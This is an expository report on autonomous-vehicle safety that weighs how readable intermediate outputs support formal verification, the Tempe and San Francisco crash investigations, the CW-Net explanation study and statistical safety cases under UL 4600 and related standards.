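One study divided the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then compared the network's output with the true values on 11,108 images. The network was correct in 67.5 per cent of images when the aircraft was heading straight, but in only 51.6 per cent when it was heading right, where it reported "straight" in 37.7 per cent. The study then replaced the camera and the network with a table of these error rates and connected the table to simple models of the controller and the aircraft's movement.

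PRISM, a program for analysing such models, then calculated the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway or turn by more than 35 degrees within a given number of steps. A forecast over 30 steps took less than a tenth of a second. Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a guard that discards an image if the network's internal values match a pattern associated with errors. About 82 per cent of the images passed, the network's accuracy on heading rose from 70 to 76 per cent, and the calculated risk of an accident fell.

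This calculation proves what happens in the model. To apply the result to a real aircraft, somebody has to accept several assumptions:

- The test images are independent samples of what the camera will see in service.
- Those conditions don't change over time.
- The simplified aircraft and controller behave enough like the real ones.

The measured error rates are also estimates from a limited sample, so Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for the accident probabilities. Within a two-hour limit, they could do so for only four steps. The intervals also don't account for errors that never occurred in the 11,108 images, even though such errors could still be possible.

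The method needs only the network's inputs and outputs, but engineers must be able to compare the outputs with the true values. Camera information reaches the controller only through the two numbers the network outputs. A policy that mapped images directly to control commands would give no position estimate to check.

### How rarely the condition may fail

Suppose a company wants at most one failure in 100 million miles. At 30 miles per hour, a mile takes two minutes, which is 1,200 frames at ten frames a second, so 100 million miles takes 120 billion frames.

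If the planner is proved safe whenever the representation meets its condition, every failure of the kind covered by the proof needs at least one frame that violates the condition. The union bound, a basic rule of probability, states that the chance of at least one of several events is no greater than the sum of their separate chances. With $p$ as the chance of a violation in any one frame, it is enough that:

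$$1.2 \times 10^{11} \times p \le 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \le 8.3 \times 10^{-12}$$

That is about 8 violations in a trillion frames. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose a target of one fatality in a billion hours, which is 300 times stricter and would allow about one violation in 36 trillion frames. Measured error rates are far higher than both. In Pham Cong and colleagues' test on nuScenes, even whole-image detection missed about 31 per cent of the episodes that required braking.

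Engineers also cannot confirm such a rate by sampling frames, because they would have to check more than 100 billion of them against the truth, which takes as much driving as testing the whole car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that engineers would have to start the driving again after a change to the planning software. With a conditional guarantee, they can redo the proof for the new planner and keep the perception data, as long as the perception system and the condition it must meet stay the same.

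Meeting the limit is enough to meet the target, but far more violations would also be acceptable, because most misses are harmless and errors last for many frames. If the detector loses a cyclist for three seconds, that makes 30 violations but at most one collision with that cyclist. If every violation belongs to an episode of that length, and one episode in 1,000 ends in a collision, the company could tolerate one violated frame in 4 million, or one three-second episode in about 3,300 hours of driving. However, the figure of one in 1,000 needs separate evidence, because it depends on the planner and the streets, and the proof doesn't cover what happens after a violation.

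Engineers who assume that frames are independent can dangerously underestimate risk, because errors persist from one frame to the next. Suppose the car hits the cyclist only if the detector misses them in ten frames in a row, and it misses them in 1 per cent of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of ten in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or one in 100 billion billion. But the cause of a miss, such as low sun or a half-hidden bicycle, is usually still there a tenth of a second later. If each miss makes the next one 90 per cent likely, the chance becomes 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about one in 260.

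Păsăreanu and colleagues' model has the same weakness, because it draws a new perception error at every step without regard to the last one.

The same issue affects the use of several sensors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose using at least two independent systems to detect each object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough to reach their target. If their failures are independent, two systems that each fail in one hour out of 30,000 would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The rate is much higher if fog blinds them both. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's constant $c$ represented this weak point in the argument about sample size.

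### What can be shown without a readable layer

Verification tools can also analyse a network directly. They typically take one image and prove that the output stays almost the same if every pixel changes by a small amount, a property called local robustness. This rules out sudden jumps in the output caused by slight noise. It doesn't cover the same scene with a cyclist half a metre further out, because moving the cyclist changes some pixels by much more than that amount. A network can also be locally robust and still wrong, giving the same dangerous steering command for every image in the range.

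Other researchers look for failures instead of proving there are none. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) uses a realistic simulator and reachability analysis to find sequences of images that lead a camera-based controller into an obstacle or off a runway. Each sequence demonstrates a fault that engineers can try to fix. A search that finds no failures is only limited evidence of safety.

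*QuantiVA* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to a guarantee by proving safety properties of a surrogate, a simpler model of how the driving system behaves as a few adjustable values in a traffic scenario change. These properties apply to the real system with a stated probability. The method divides the range of values into safe regions with different levels of guarantee and unsafe regions with confirmed examples of failure.

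Researchers tried the method on InterFuser, an end-to-end system that combines camera and lidar data. They certified five scenarios as safe and found three discrepancies in its behavior that ordinary testing would be unlikely to detect. In the van scene, the adjustable values might be the cyclist's speed and starting time. A guarantee over those values wouldn't cover a ladder in the road or lighting that the simulator can't reproduce.

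For such tests, engineers write the property in terms of the positions and speeds in the simulator, so the car itself doesn't need a readable layer. But without one, they can't split the claim by proving the planner safe for all correct inputs and then measuring perception separately, so a change to any part of the network puts the whole guarantee in doubt.

### Four end-to-end autopilots and four modular ones

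In *Rigorous Simulation-based Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2024) consider formal verification of a complete driving system virtually impossible because the system is complex and its perception is a black box. They propose instead systematic testing at the point where a careful driver should switch from waiting to going.

At a junction, for example, their software calculates how long the car needs to cross. If the car needs 4 seconds and another vehicle is approaching at 6 metres per second, the car can cross safely only if the other vehicle is at least 24 metres away. The tests place the other vehicle around that distance. In every test, the car has at least one safe option, so a collision can't be blamed on an impossible situation.

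Li, Sifakis and colleagues first tested four modular autopilots: Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into the CARLA and LGSVL simulators. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025), they then applied the same method to InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive.

| Situation | End-to-end autopilots | Modular autopilots |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | All could wait and merge safely, but two sometimes left the road | All could wait and merge safely, and none left the road |
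| Changing lanes | Three waited even when the way was clear | One was overcautious |
| Crossing at a yield sign | None gave way safely | Three gave way safely |
| Crossing at traffic lights | Two never stopped and one always did | Three could both stop and cross safely |
| Failed an easier test but passed a harder one | All four | Apollo only |

Both groups had accidents and broke traffic rules. The end-to-end systems also failed at basic tasks, such as staying on the road and following the given route. LMDrive often turned right at a junction when its route went straight, and sometimes drove onto the pavement. InterFuser and MILE seemed to do well at traffic lights, but both systems drove through a light that was already red when Li and colleagues showed them one.

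InterFuser's results also show that a planner with a run-time module can still cause collisions. Its module adjusts the vehicle's speed according to nearby vehicles, obstacles and their possible movements. In one merging test, five runs from the same starting point had four different outcomes: InterFuser waited safely, merged safely, hit the other vehicle or was hit by it.

The last row of the table affects how useful the tests are. Engineers save a great deal of effort if passing the hardest case implies passing the easier ones. That implication doesn't hold for planners that fail an easier test after passing a harder one, so engineers have to test those planners on the easier cases too.

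The comparison does not isolate the effect of readability. According to the method described in 2024, the simulator gives the modular autopilots the state of their surroundings, while the end-to-end autopilots have to work from simulated sensor data. The modular systems may therefore have avoided perception errors altogether, in which case the comparison tested only their planning but tested the end-to-end systems as a whole. The end-to-end autopilots also had top speeds of only 4 to 6.5 metres per second, which could hide faults that appear at higher speeds. Transfuser always stopped at the lights because it was too slow to clear the 20-metre junction in the five seconds allowed. The comparison also included no planner like P3, which has learned parts and a readable bottleneck.

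The team did find the modular systems easier to analyse. They attributed the accidents mainly to planners that overestimated what the car could do when it switched from approaching carefully to crossing, and they identified unrealistic assumptions about acceleration and braking. Most modular autopilots define their acceleration and braking rates explicitly, so the team could calculate stopping distances from them. For the end-to-end systems, they had to find the distances by moving an obstacle further away until the car stopped in time. The RSS formula requires the minimum braking rate the car will ever apply, which a series of successful stops can't establish for a network that might brake less next time.

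## Do readable outputs help people find the cause of a failure?

Researchers can repeat a planner's failure in simulation, but crash investigators have only a single event and whatever the car recorded. In two well-documented crashes, the record included readable outputs, such as the system's labels for nearby objects and its forecasts of where they would go. These outputs helped investigators locate the faults, but had not led anyone to fix those faults before the crashes.

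### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

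The car's system detected objects with radar, lidar and cameras, and classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted each object's path and changed the car's plan if that path crossed the car's. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
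|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

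The system based its predictions on an object's tracking history (where it had already detected the object) and on a goal that depended on the object's class. For a vehicle in a lane, for example, the goal was usually to drive along that lane. When the classification changed, the system stopped using the history. It gave "other" objects no goal, so it treated them as stationary.

Each time the system relabelled the woman, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways towards the car's lane. Even when a label lasted long enough for the system to build up some history, it predicted her path wrongly, because it assumed that the goal of a vehicle or a bicycle was to travel along the left lane.

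Labelling the pedestrian correctly might not have been enough either. The design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the system assigned them no goal. It could still have predicted her crossing from her speed, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

The car had enough room to stop for much of this time. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was travelling at 44.8 mph (20 metres per second), about 74 metres from the point of impact. ATG limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and its rate of increase to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed. Computing and brake delays aside, it could have stopped if it had made a correct prediction by about 2.3 seconds before impact.

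At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the object on the right. At 1.2 seconds, it predicted that the bicycle would be fully in the car's path, so steering around it was no longer possible. Avoiding the crash now required harder braking than ATG's limits allowed, which the system treated as an emergency.

In an emergency, the system held back braking for one second, a step ATG called action suppression. During that second, the system would check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator would take over. ATG told investigators that it added the delay because false alarms could otherwise cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began, and the car travelled about 19 metres during it.

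After the delay, the system would brake up to its limits only if that could still prevent the collision. Braking could no longer prevent it, so the system sounded an alert and began a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact. The design did not allow hard braking just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

### What the recorded outputs contributed

The timeline depended on recorded intermediate outputs, but many of NTSB's other findings came from elsewhere.

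| Finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The labels and predicted paths kept changing | Outputs recorded by the driving system |
| The system briefly planned to steer around the woman | Recorded plans |
| A change of label discarded the tracking history | Recorded outputs and the system's design |
| The one-second delay was deliberate | The system's design and ATG's explanation |
| The operator was looking down | Video from inside the car |
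| The car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off | Information from Volvo and ATG |
| ATG supervised its operators poorly | The company's policies, training and operations |

Without the design information, investigators could have misread the log. They might have attributed the one second without emergency braking to a slow computer. They might also have attributed the prediction that a moving object would stay still to a software bug, when the software was doing what its designers had specified.

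The log also gives some evidence that the plan depended on the readable layer. When the system placed the object partly in the car's lane, the plan changed to go around it. When it predicted that the bicycle would be fully in the car's path, the emergency procedure began. This evidence is weaker than a dependence test would give, because other inputs changed at the same time.

Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that in a modular system, errors in one module carry forward into the next. In Tempe, the unstable labels caused bad forecasts, which did not indicate a need to brake. The error reached the plan through the same modular design that allowed investigators to trace it.

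If the car had used a direct policy, investigators would still have had the video, the car's speed and its planned path. They could also have run a dependence test by editing the woman out of the sensor data. But they would have had no record of label changes to lead them to the rule that discarded her history.

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that ATG revised its software after the crash to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes. ATG also removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

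ATG then ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software. It reported that this version would have classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. This is limited evidence that the change in path prediction helped, because ATG ran the simulation itself and the new version included other changes.

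The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, rather than the software's failure, as the probable cause. It found that her phone had distracted her. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. The NTSB listed ATG's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Investigators could not have learned any of this from the car's labels and forecasts.

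Having readable outputs did not lead ATG to fix the fault before the crash, although its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. An engineer could have found the weakness by reading the rule for pedestrians away from crosswalks, or by simulating a pedestrian crossing away from one. The NTSB concluded that ATG had not adequately managed the risks it anticipated from the system's limitations, including the system's inability to classify this pedestrian or predict her path.

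### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes, and included Exponent's report in a filing to California's utilities regulator (Cruise, 2024). Exponent's engineers reviewed the car's perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, along with the video and the system's documentation. They also interviewed Cruise's employees.

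The Cruise car detected the pedestrian and correctly classified her 38.3 seconds before hitting her. It tracked her until shortly after the Nissan struck her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. The system's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But when it planned the car's own path, it did not account for a possible collision, or for the chance that one might push either of them into the car's lane.

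As the pedestrian tumbled over the Nissan, the system classified and tracked her only intermittently. It last classified her correctly about 0.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The car began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact because it had detected occupied space ahead. This detection came too late, and the car slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph.

Exponent calculated that, to avoid the pedestrian, the car would have needed to request braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, about when she landed in its lane. Exponent concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But an attentive driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

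The car worked out where it had been hit from the pedestrian's last tracked position. Just before impact, the lidar sensors used for this could detect only her raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane. The system therefore wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. This triggered a manoeuvre to stop in the outermost lane instead of the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered.

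The car was already in the outermost lane when it first stopped, but its stored map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the system did not accept that position as a suitable place to stop. It started moving again less than a tenth of a second later and reached 7.7 mph.

The pedestrian's feet and lower legs stayed visible to a side camera throughout. The system briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track them. It eventually stopped the car because the left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which it treated as a vehicle fault.

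Exponent ruled out the intermittent classification as a cause of the dragging, although the Tempe report had implicated a similar problem. Cruise's collision response treated every object other than a vehicle or another large object as if it were a person, so losing the "pedestrian" label made no difference. The errors in the pedestrian's tracked position and in the map did affect the response. To work out which errors mattered, Exponent needed to know how the software used each value, as well as what the values were.

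Engineers could have found the map error before the crash by comparing the map with the street. The position error would have been harder to foresee, because they would have had to test a collision in which the person was almost hidden from the lidar at impact.

### Access to the record

Cruise's staff could inspect this record, but regulators initially had a much less complete account. A law firm's investigation, included in the same Cruise filing, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with government officials on 3 October. Cruise's representatives intended to show the full video and rely on it to explain what happened. In three of the meetings, internet problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video fully or clearly, and the Cruise staff did not tell them about the dragging.

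California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars on 24 October, accusing the company of withholding information about the car's second movement, when it dragged someone. The video showed the dragging, so nobody needed to interpret a neural network to know it had happened. At that stage, officials were limited by what Cruise had told and shown them, and a different planner design would not have changed that.

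The public can't check much of Exponent's analysis. Stanford CIS (2024), a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, points out that the report is "heavily redacted" and that Exponent is known for working with defendants. The redacted material includes details of how the car combined its data to detect a collision. Exponent also relied on data and documents from Cruise, and said it did not have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Other engineers can follow Exponent's explanation, but they can't use the public version to test whether another explanation fits the data better.

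### CW-Net

A person in a moving car may have only seconds to understand what the planner is doing, far less than the months investigators can spend on a log. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) tested whether readable outputs could help such a person understand a planner while it was driving. The researchers came from MIT, Harvard and the self-driving company Motional, and *Nature* published the work in September 2026.

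The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) adds readable concepts to a planner that has already been trained. The original planner takes a list of detected objects, generates candidate paths, and computes unlabelled features for each path. Its last layer turns those features into a reward, which is higher for paths that look more like human driving. The planner picks the path with the highest reward.

CW-Net replaces that last layer with two new ones:

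$$r'_i = R'(C(z_i)), \qquad \hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{i}} \;\text{ where }\; \hat{i} = \arg\max_i r'_i$$

Here $z_i$ contains the unlabelled features for candidate path $\tau_i$. The classifier $C$ turns them into scores for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The new reward layer $R'$ calculates the reward $r'_i$ from those scores alone. The planner then drives $\hat{\tau}$, the path with the highest reward.

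The researchers trained the classifier on labelled driving situations and trained the new reward layer to choose the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network unchanged. In closed-loop simulation, CW-Net's results differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent on every driving measure.

Everything that affects the choice between candidate paths has to pass through the concept scores, so Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful. This connection is stronger than a side output's, but it applies only to the choice. A separate part of the network generates the candidates, and the concepts don't explain why a safer path might be missing from the set.

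The names of the concepts can also mislead. On held-out data, the classifier's average precision was 23 per cent and its recall was 77 per cent, so on average roughly three in four of the situations it assigned to a concept did not belong there. Even if the planner used a score labelled "approaching stopped vehicle", there may not have been a stopped vehicle, and the score may also respond to other things.

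The dashboard showed the concept scores for the chosen path. But the planner chose that path because its reward was higher than the others', so a full explanation would also need the scores of the paths it rejected. And although CW-Net closely imitates the original planner, an explanation of CW-Net's choice in one scene doesn't prove that the original planner would have chosen the same path for the same reason.

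### Tests with a safety driver

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real self-driving car with an experienced safety driver. They state that every test took place on a closed course or a private lot. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's own account, says that the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

In one test, the car repeatedly stopped just before a passenger pick-up area. The driver thought the area was the cause, but the score for "close to another vehicle" was high. When the driver moved the car farther from some parked vehicles, the score fell and the car started driving again. This supports the explanation that the car stopped because of the parked vehicles, although moving it also changed its position relative to everything else.

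At another location, the car kept stopping beside a traffic cone. The driver blamed the cone, but the score for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose shortly before each stop. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place with almost the same pattern of scores and speeds.

Removing the cone showed that the driver's explanation was wrong. It didn't show what had caused the false "stopped vehicle" reading, and Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net's outputs can't show why it rates a scene as similar to its training examples. A more direct test of the researchers' explanation would be to lower only the "stopped vehicle" score by hand and see whether the car kept going.

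The driver's misunderstanding in the cyclist tests was more dangerous. The car stopped safely every time, and MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the driver assumed it stopped because it had detected the cyclist. But the score for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed this over several runs and began to switch on self-driving mode at lower speeds.

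A later analysis showed that the driver was right to be careful. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists and chose paths on which the car would have hit them. A separate rule-based safety system had overridden the planner and stopped the car.

The dashboard also showed the perception system's detections on a map, so the cyclist was presumably visible there. A correct detection followed by a safe stop would have supported the driver's false belief. A readable display can encourage misplaced trust even when everything on it is true.

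The low score showed that there was a problem but not what caused it. Kenny and colleagues later found that input features were missing, but elsewhere they suggest that there may have been too few training scenes with cyclists, or that the training loss may have been ineffective. A safety driver can slow down without knowing which explanation is correct, but an engineer has to find out, because each would need a different repair.

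### The online study

Kenny and colleagues also showed 120 people online versions of the three situations. One group saw the CW-Net explanation and the other saw a generic one. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, incorrect belief. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net and 5.46 with the generic explanation. This difference of 1.58 standard deviations is large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

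This shows that the explanations can persuade people to give up a false belief. However, the driver's first belief was wrong in all three situations, so accepting the explanation always improved people's understanding. The study didn't include cases where the driver was right and CW-Net was wrong. Such cases could be common given the classifier's low precision, and accepting the explanation would then make people's understanding worse.

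MIT News describes larger online studies, based on situations recorded in Las Vegas, in which CW-Net significantly improved people's ability to predict the car's behavior. Predicting what the car will do next is closer to what a safety driver needs than agreeing less with a wrong explanation. However, people answering questions online don't have to watch the road, read a screen and decide whether to brake at the same time.

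The time available also matters. In the cyclist tests, the driver could watch the score over repeated runs and adjust before the next one. Atakishiyev and colleagues note that a takeover usually lasts a few seconds. In Tempe, the system did not predict that the bicycle would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, so even an attentive operator who was shown that prediction would have had very little time to use it.

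## Which parts of a safety case can a readable representation support?

A safety case is a company's argument, with evidence, that crashes will be rare enough for its cars to carry passengers without a driver. The company has to make this argument in advance, whereas the investigators in Tempe and San Francisco each worked backwards from a single crash. A readable representation can supply some of the evidence. If it is a bottleneck, it can also justify a step in the argument that, for other designs, the company has to establish by testing the whole car.

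### A small safety case

Suppose a company makes this top claim about the car from the street scene: the car is acceptably safe when it carries passengers without a driver, by day, in one city, on streets with a limit of 50 kilometres per hour. Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain. The company supports the top claim with four sub-claims:

- **Perception:** in those conditions, the car detects other road users and locates them within stated error limits.
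- **Planning:** when the car's record of the scene is within those limits, the car chooses a path that doesn't cause a collision.
- **Run-time checks:** when the planner proposes a dangerous path, a separate checker prevents the car from driving it.
- **Operation:** the car stays within its domain, and the company notices, reports and repairs faults.

Each sub-claim needs evidence, and the evidence can have a defeater, which is a fact that stops it from supporting the claim even if every measurement is accurate.

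| Sub-claim | Evidence from a bottleneck | Evidence from a side output | Evidence from a direct policy | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Error rates of the record the planner uses | Error rates of the display | Behavior in staged scenes, such as stopping for a cyclist | Test scenes that differ from the real streets |
| Planning | Proofs and tests on correct records | Tests of the whole system | Tests of the whole system | A learned shortcut, or an object the record can't represent |
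| Run-time checks | Paths the checker rejects, and how often planner and checker miss the same object | Paths the checker rejects | Paths the checker rejects | A cause that blinds planner and checker together |
| Operation | Trends in the errors the planner had to work with | Trends in the display's errors | Trends in braking, near misses and crashes | A company that doesn't examine or disclose its records |

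Suppose tests show that the car's boxes miss one cyclist in 1,000. With a bottleneck, the planner then has no information about one cyclist in 1,000. With a side output, the path branch might fail to respond to one cyclist in 100, or it might respond to some of the cyclists that the boxes miss. The measured miss rate is equally accurate in both cars, but it is evidence about the information behind the plan only in the car with the bottleneck.

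The company also has to show that the sub-claims add up to the top claim. Let $R$ mean that the record stays within its limits throughout a trip, and let $C$ mean that the car causes a collision with another road user. Then:

$$P(C) \le P(\text{not } R) + P(C \mid R)$$

This holds for every design that produces a record, including one with a side output. With a bottleneck, engineers can use a conditional guarantee to show that the last term, $P(C \mid R)$, is close to zero before the car is driven. If the record is a side output, they have to estimate that term by driving the whole system, as they would for a direct policy.

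Even with a bottleneck, the argument has gaps. Neither term covers a ladder in the lane, because a ladder isn't a road user. The company needs separate evidence that the car handles such objects and that its steering and brakes follow the chosen path.

A run-time checker can support the third sub-claim whichever planner the car uses, so the bottleneck's advantage is smaller here. If the planner misses one cyclist in 1,000, and low sun makes the planner and checker both miss one in 5,000, the checker reduces the danger only fivefold. When both keep readable records, engineers can measure this overlap by comparing them. A direct policy gives engineers only the proposed path, which may avoid a cyclist by luck.

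Readability contributes least to the sub-claim on operation. Staff can use it to find a fault before it hurts anybody, for example by counting how often a cyclist within 30 metres disappears from the record for more than half a second. If the count doubles in November, they can investigate low sun or wet lenses. However, Uber's readable labels and forecasts did not prevent the Tempe crash, and Cruise got into trouble with regulators because of what its staff told them.

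### Evidence from miles driven

A company could point to its whole fleet's performance instead of arguing from the parts. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, calculates how much driving this would take.

Suppose a car has a failure rate of $F$ per mile and its miles are independent. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without a failure is $(1-F)^n$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the true rate is below $F$, the company needs enough failure-free miles that a car with rate $F$ would have had a failure with probability $C$:

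$$C = 1-(1-F)^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-F)}$$

For a small $F$, $\ln(1-F)$ is almost exactly $-F$. At 95 per cent confidence, $\ln(0.05)$ is about −3, which gives a simple rule:

$$n \approx \frac{3}{F}$$

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

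The rule applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and few fleets will have that record. With one death, the same calculation requires about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate itself takes much longer, because the precision depends on the number of deaths observed. An estimate within 20 per cent requires data on about 96 deaths.

| What the company wants to show, at 95 per cent confidence | Miles needed |
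|---|---|
| Fewer reported injuries than the US rate of 77 per 100 million miles, after none | 3.9 million |
| Fewer deaths than the US rate, after none | 275 million |
| Fewer deaths than the US rate, after one | 435 million |
| The death rate to within 20 per cent, if it equals the US rate | 8.8 billion |

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reported more than 200 million driverless miles in August 2026 in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving those cars over 200 million miles, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is still above the US rate.

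The evidence on injuries can be much stronger because injuries are more common. At the 2013 US rate, 200 million miles would include about 154 reported injuries, so a large improvement should be visible. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, from December 2025, claims a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries compared with human drivers. The post doesn't give the crash counts or explain the comparison.

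The choice of human benchmark matters. The US average includes motorways, rural roads, lorries and motorcycles, while a taxi fleet spends most of its time on city streets. Some human crashes also go unreported. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that including them would raise the injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles, and the crash rate from 190 to 382. If a company counts every scratch on its own cars but compares the total with human crashes reported to the police, its cars will look worse than they are.

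Outsiders can check part of this. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, has asked NHTSA to make companies also report the miles driven with the system engaged, because a crash rate can't be calculated from crash counts alone.

A fleet can also have a low overall injury rate and still be more dangerous to one group of people. Suppose human drivers on some set of streets injure 100 people, 3 of them cyclists, and a driverless fleet covering the same distance injures 10 people, 6 of them cyclists. The fleet has cut injuries by 90 per cent but doubled the number of cyclists hurt. Phil Koopman argues in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, that safety involves more than a net failure rate, which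 leaves out problems such as negligent driving and the transfer of risk from one group to another. A readable log can help engineers find out whether the cars detected those six cyclists.

### New software and old miles

The calculation treats every mile as a trial of the same driving system, but companies keep changing the system. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which it collects difficult moments from millions of miles a week, retrains its models, tests them and releases them.

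Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives new software every ten weeks, so each version covers 40 million miles. If a version has no deaths in those miles, the upper limit on its death rate is 7.5 per 100 million miles, nearly seven times the US rate. The fleet's total might be 500 million miles by then, but combining the versions' miles assumes that no update made the cars more dangerous.

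Mileage from before an update can still support a safety claim about the new version. If the company could show that the new version is at most 1.2 times as dangerous as the old one, an upper limit of 1.5 deaths per 100 million miles for the old version would become 1.8 for the new one. The 1.2 is hard to establish because a small change to a large network can improve its driving almost everywhere but break its response to one kind of junction, and replaying last year's crashes won't necessarily reveal this.

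A readable bottleneck can support a conditional guarantee, which lets engineers replace either the planner or the perception network and keep the evidence for the other.

Engineers can reuse old driving to test a new perception network by replaying the recorded camera and lidar data and comparing the network's record of road users with their true positions. This works because the data are what the network would have received if it had been in the car. They can replay the same data through a direct policy, but its output is a path, and a path that differs from the recorded one may be equally good. Even for perception, the recordings count as a test only if the network hasn't trained on them. Companies most want to train on their difficult recordings, which are also the most valuable for testing.

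All of this rests on several assumptions:

- **The part that engineers mean to keep hasn't changed.** A new planner leaves perception alone in MP3 and QuAD, but not under P3's joint training.
- **The record keeps its meaning.** A planner tuned to the old network's probabilities may slow down too late if the new network reports lower ones.
- **Nothing bypasses the record.** If the planner also receives unlabelled features, a new perception network can alter the plan while the boxes stay exactly the same.
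- **The hardware is the same.** Moving a camera can change a detector's errors without any change to its software.
- **The old evidence covers the situations that the new planner gets into.** This may be the hardest to satisfy, because the planner decides where the car goes and therefore what its sensors see.

A made-up example shows how the last assumption can fail. The detector misses one in 1,000 cyclists who first appear more than 10 metres ahead, and one in 50 who first appear closer. The old planner stayed two metres from parked vans, so only 5 per cent of cyclists first appeared within 10 metres. The new planner drives one metre from the vans and sees less of the ground behind them, so the share rises to 20 per cent. The overall rate of missed cyclists rises from 0.20 to 0.48 per cent, even though the detector is unchanged.

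Engineers can update the overall error rate for a new planner if they recorded the error rate at each distance to a cyclist. They run the new planner in simulation, measure how often cyclists appear at each distance, and use those frequencies to weight the recorded error rates. They couldn't do this with only an average error rate or the fleet's total mileage.

The company can then use fleet mileage to test its reasoning. If the safety case predicts one needless emergency stop per 10,000 miles and the fleet has one per 2,000, some part of the argument is wrong. The company needs only a few weeks of driving to discover this.

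### What the rules require in 2026

None of the international standards or rules discussed here require a car to have a readable intermediate representation. They focus on whether the company has identified the hazards and can justify its claims.

Three standards are especially relevant. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products and is built around the safety case. It doesn't require a particular technology, so a company can apply it to a direct policy. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a working perception system that misses cyclists at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. All three require the company to produce evidence about weaknesses like the missed cyclists, and a readable layer may make that evidence easier to collect.

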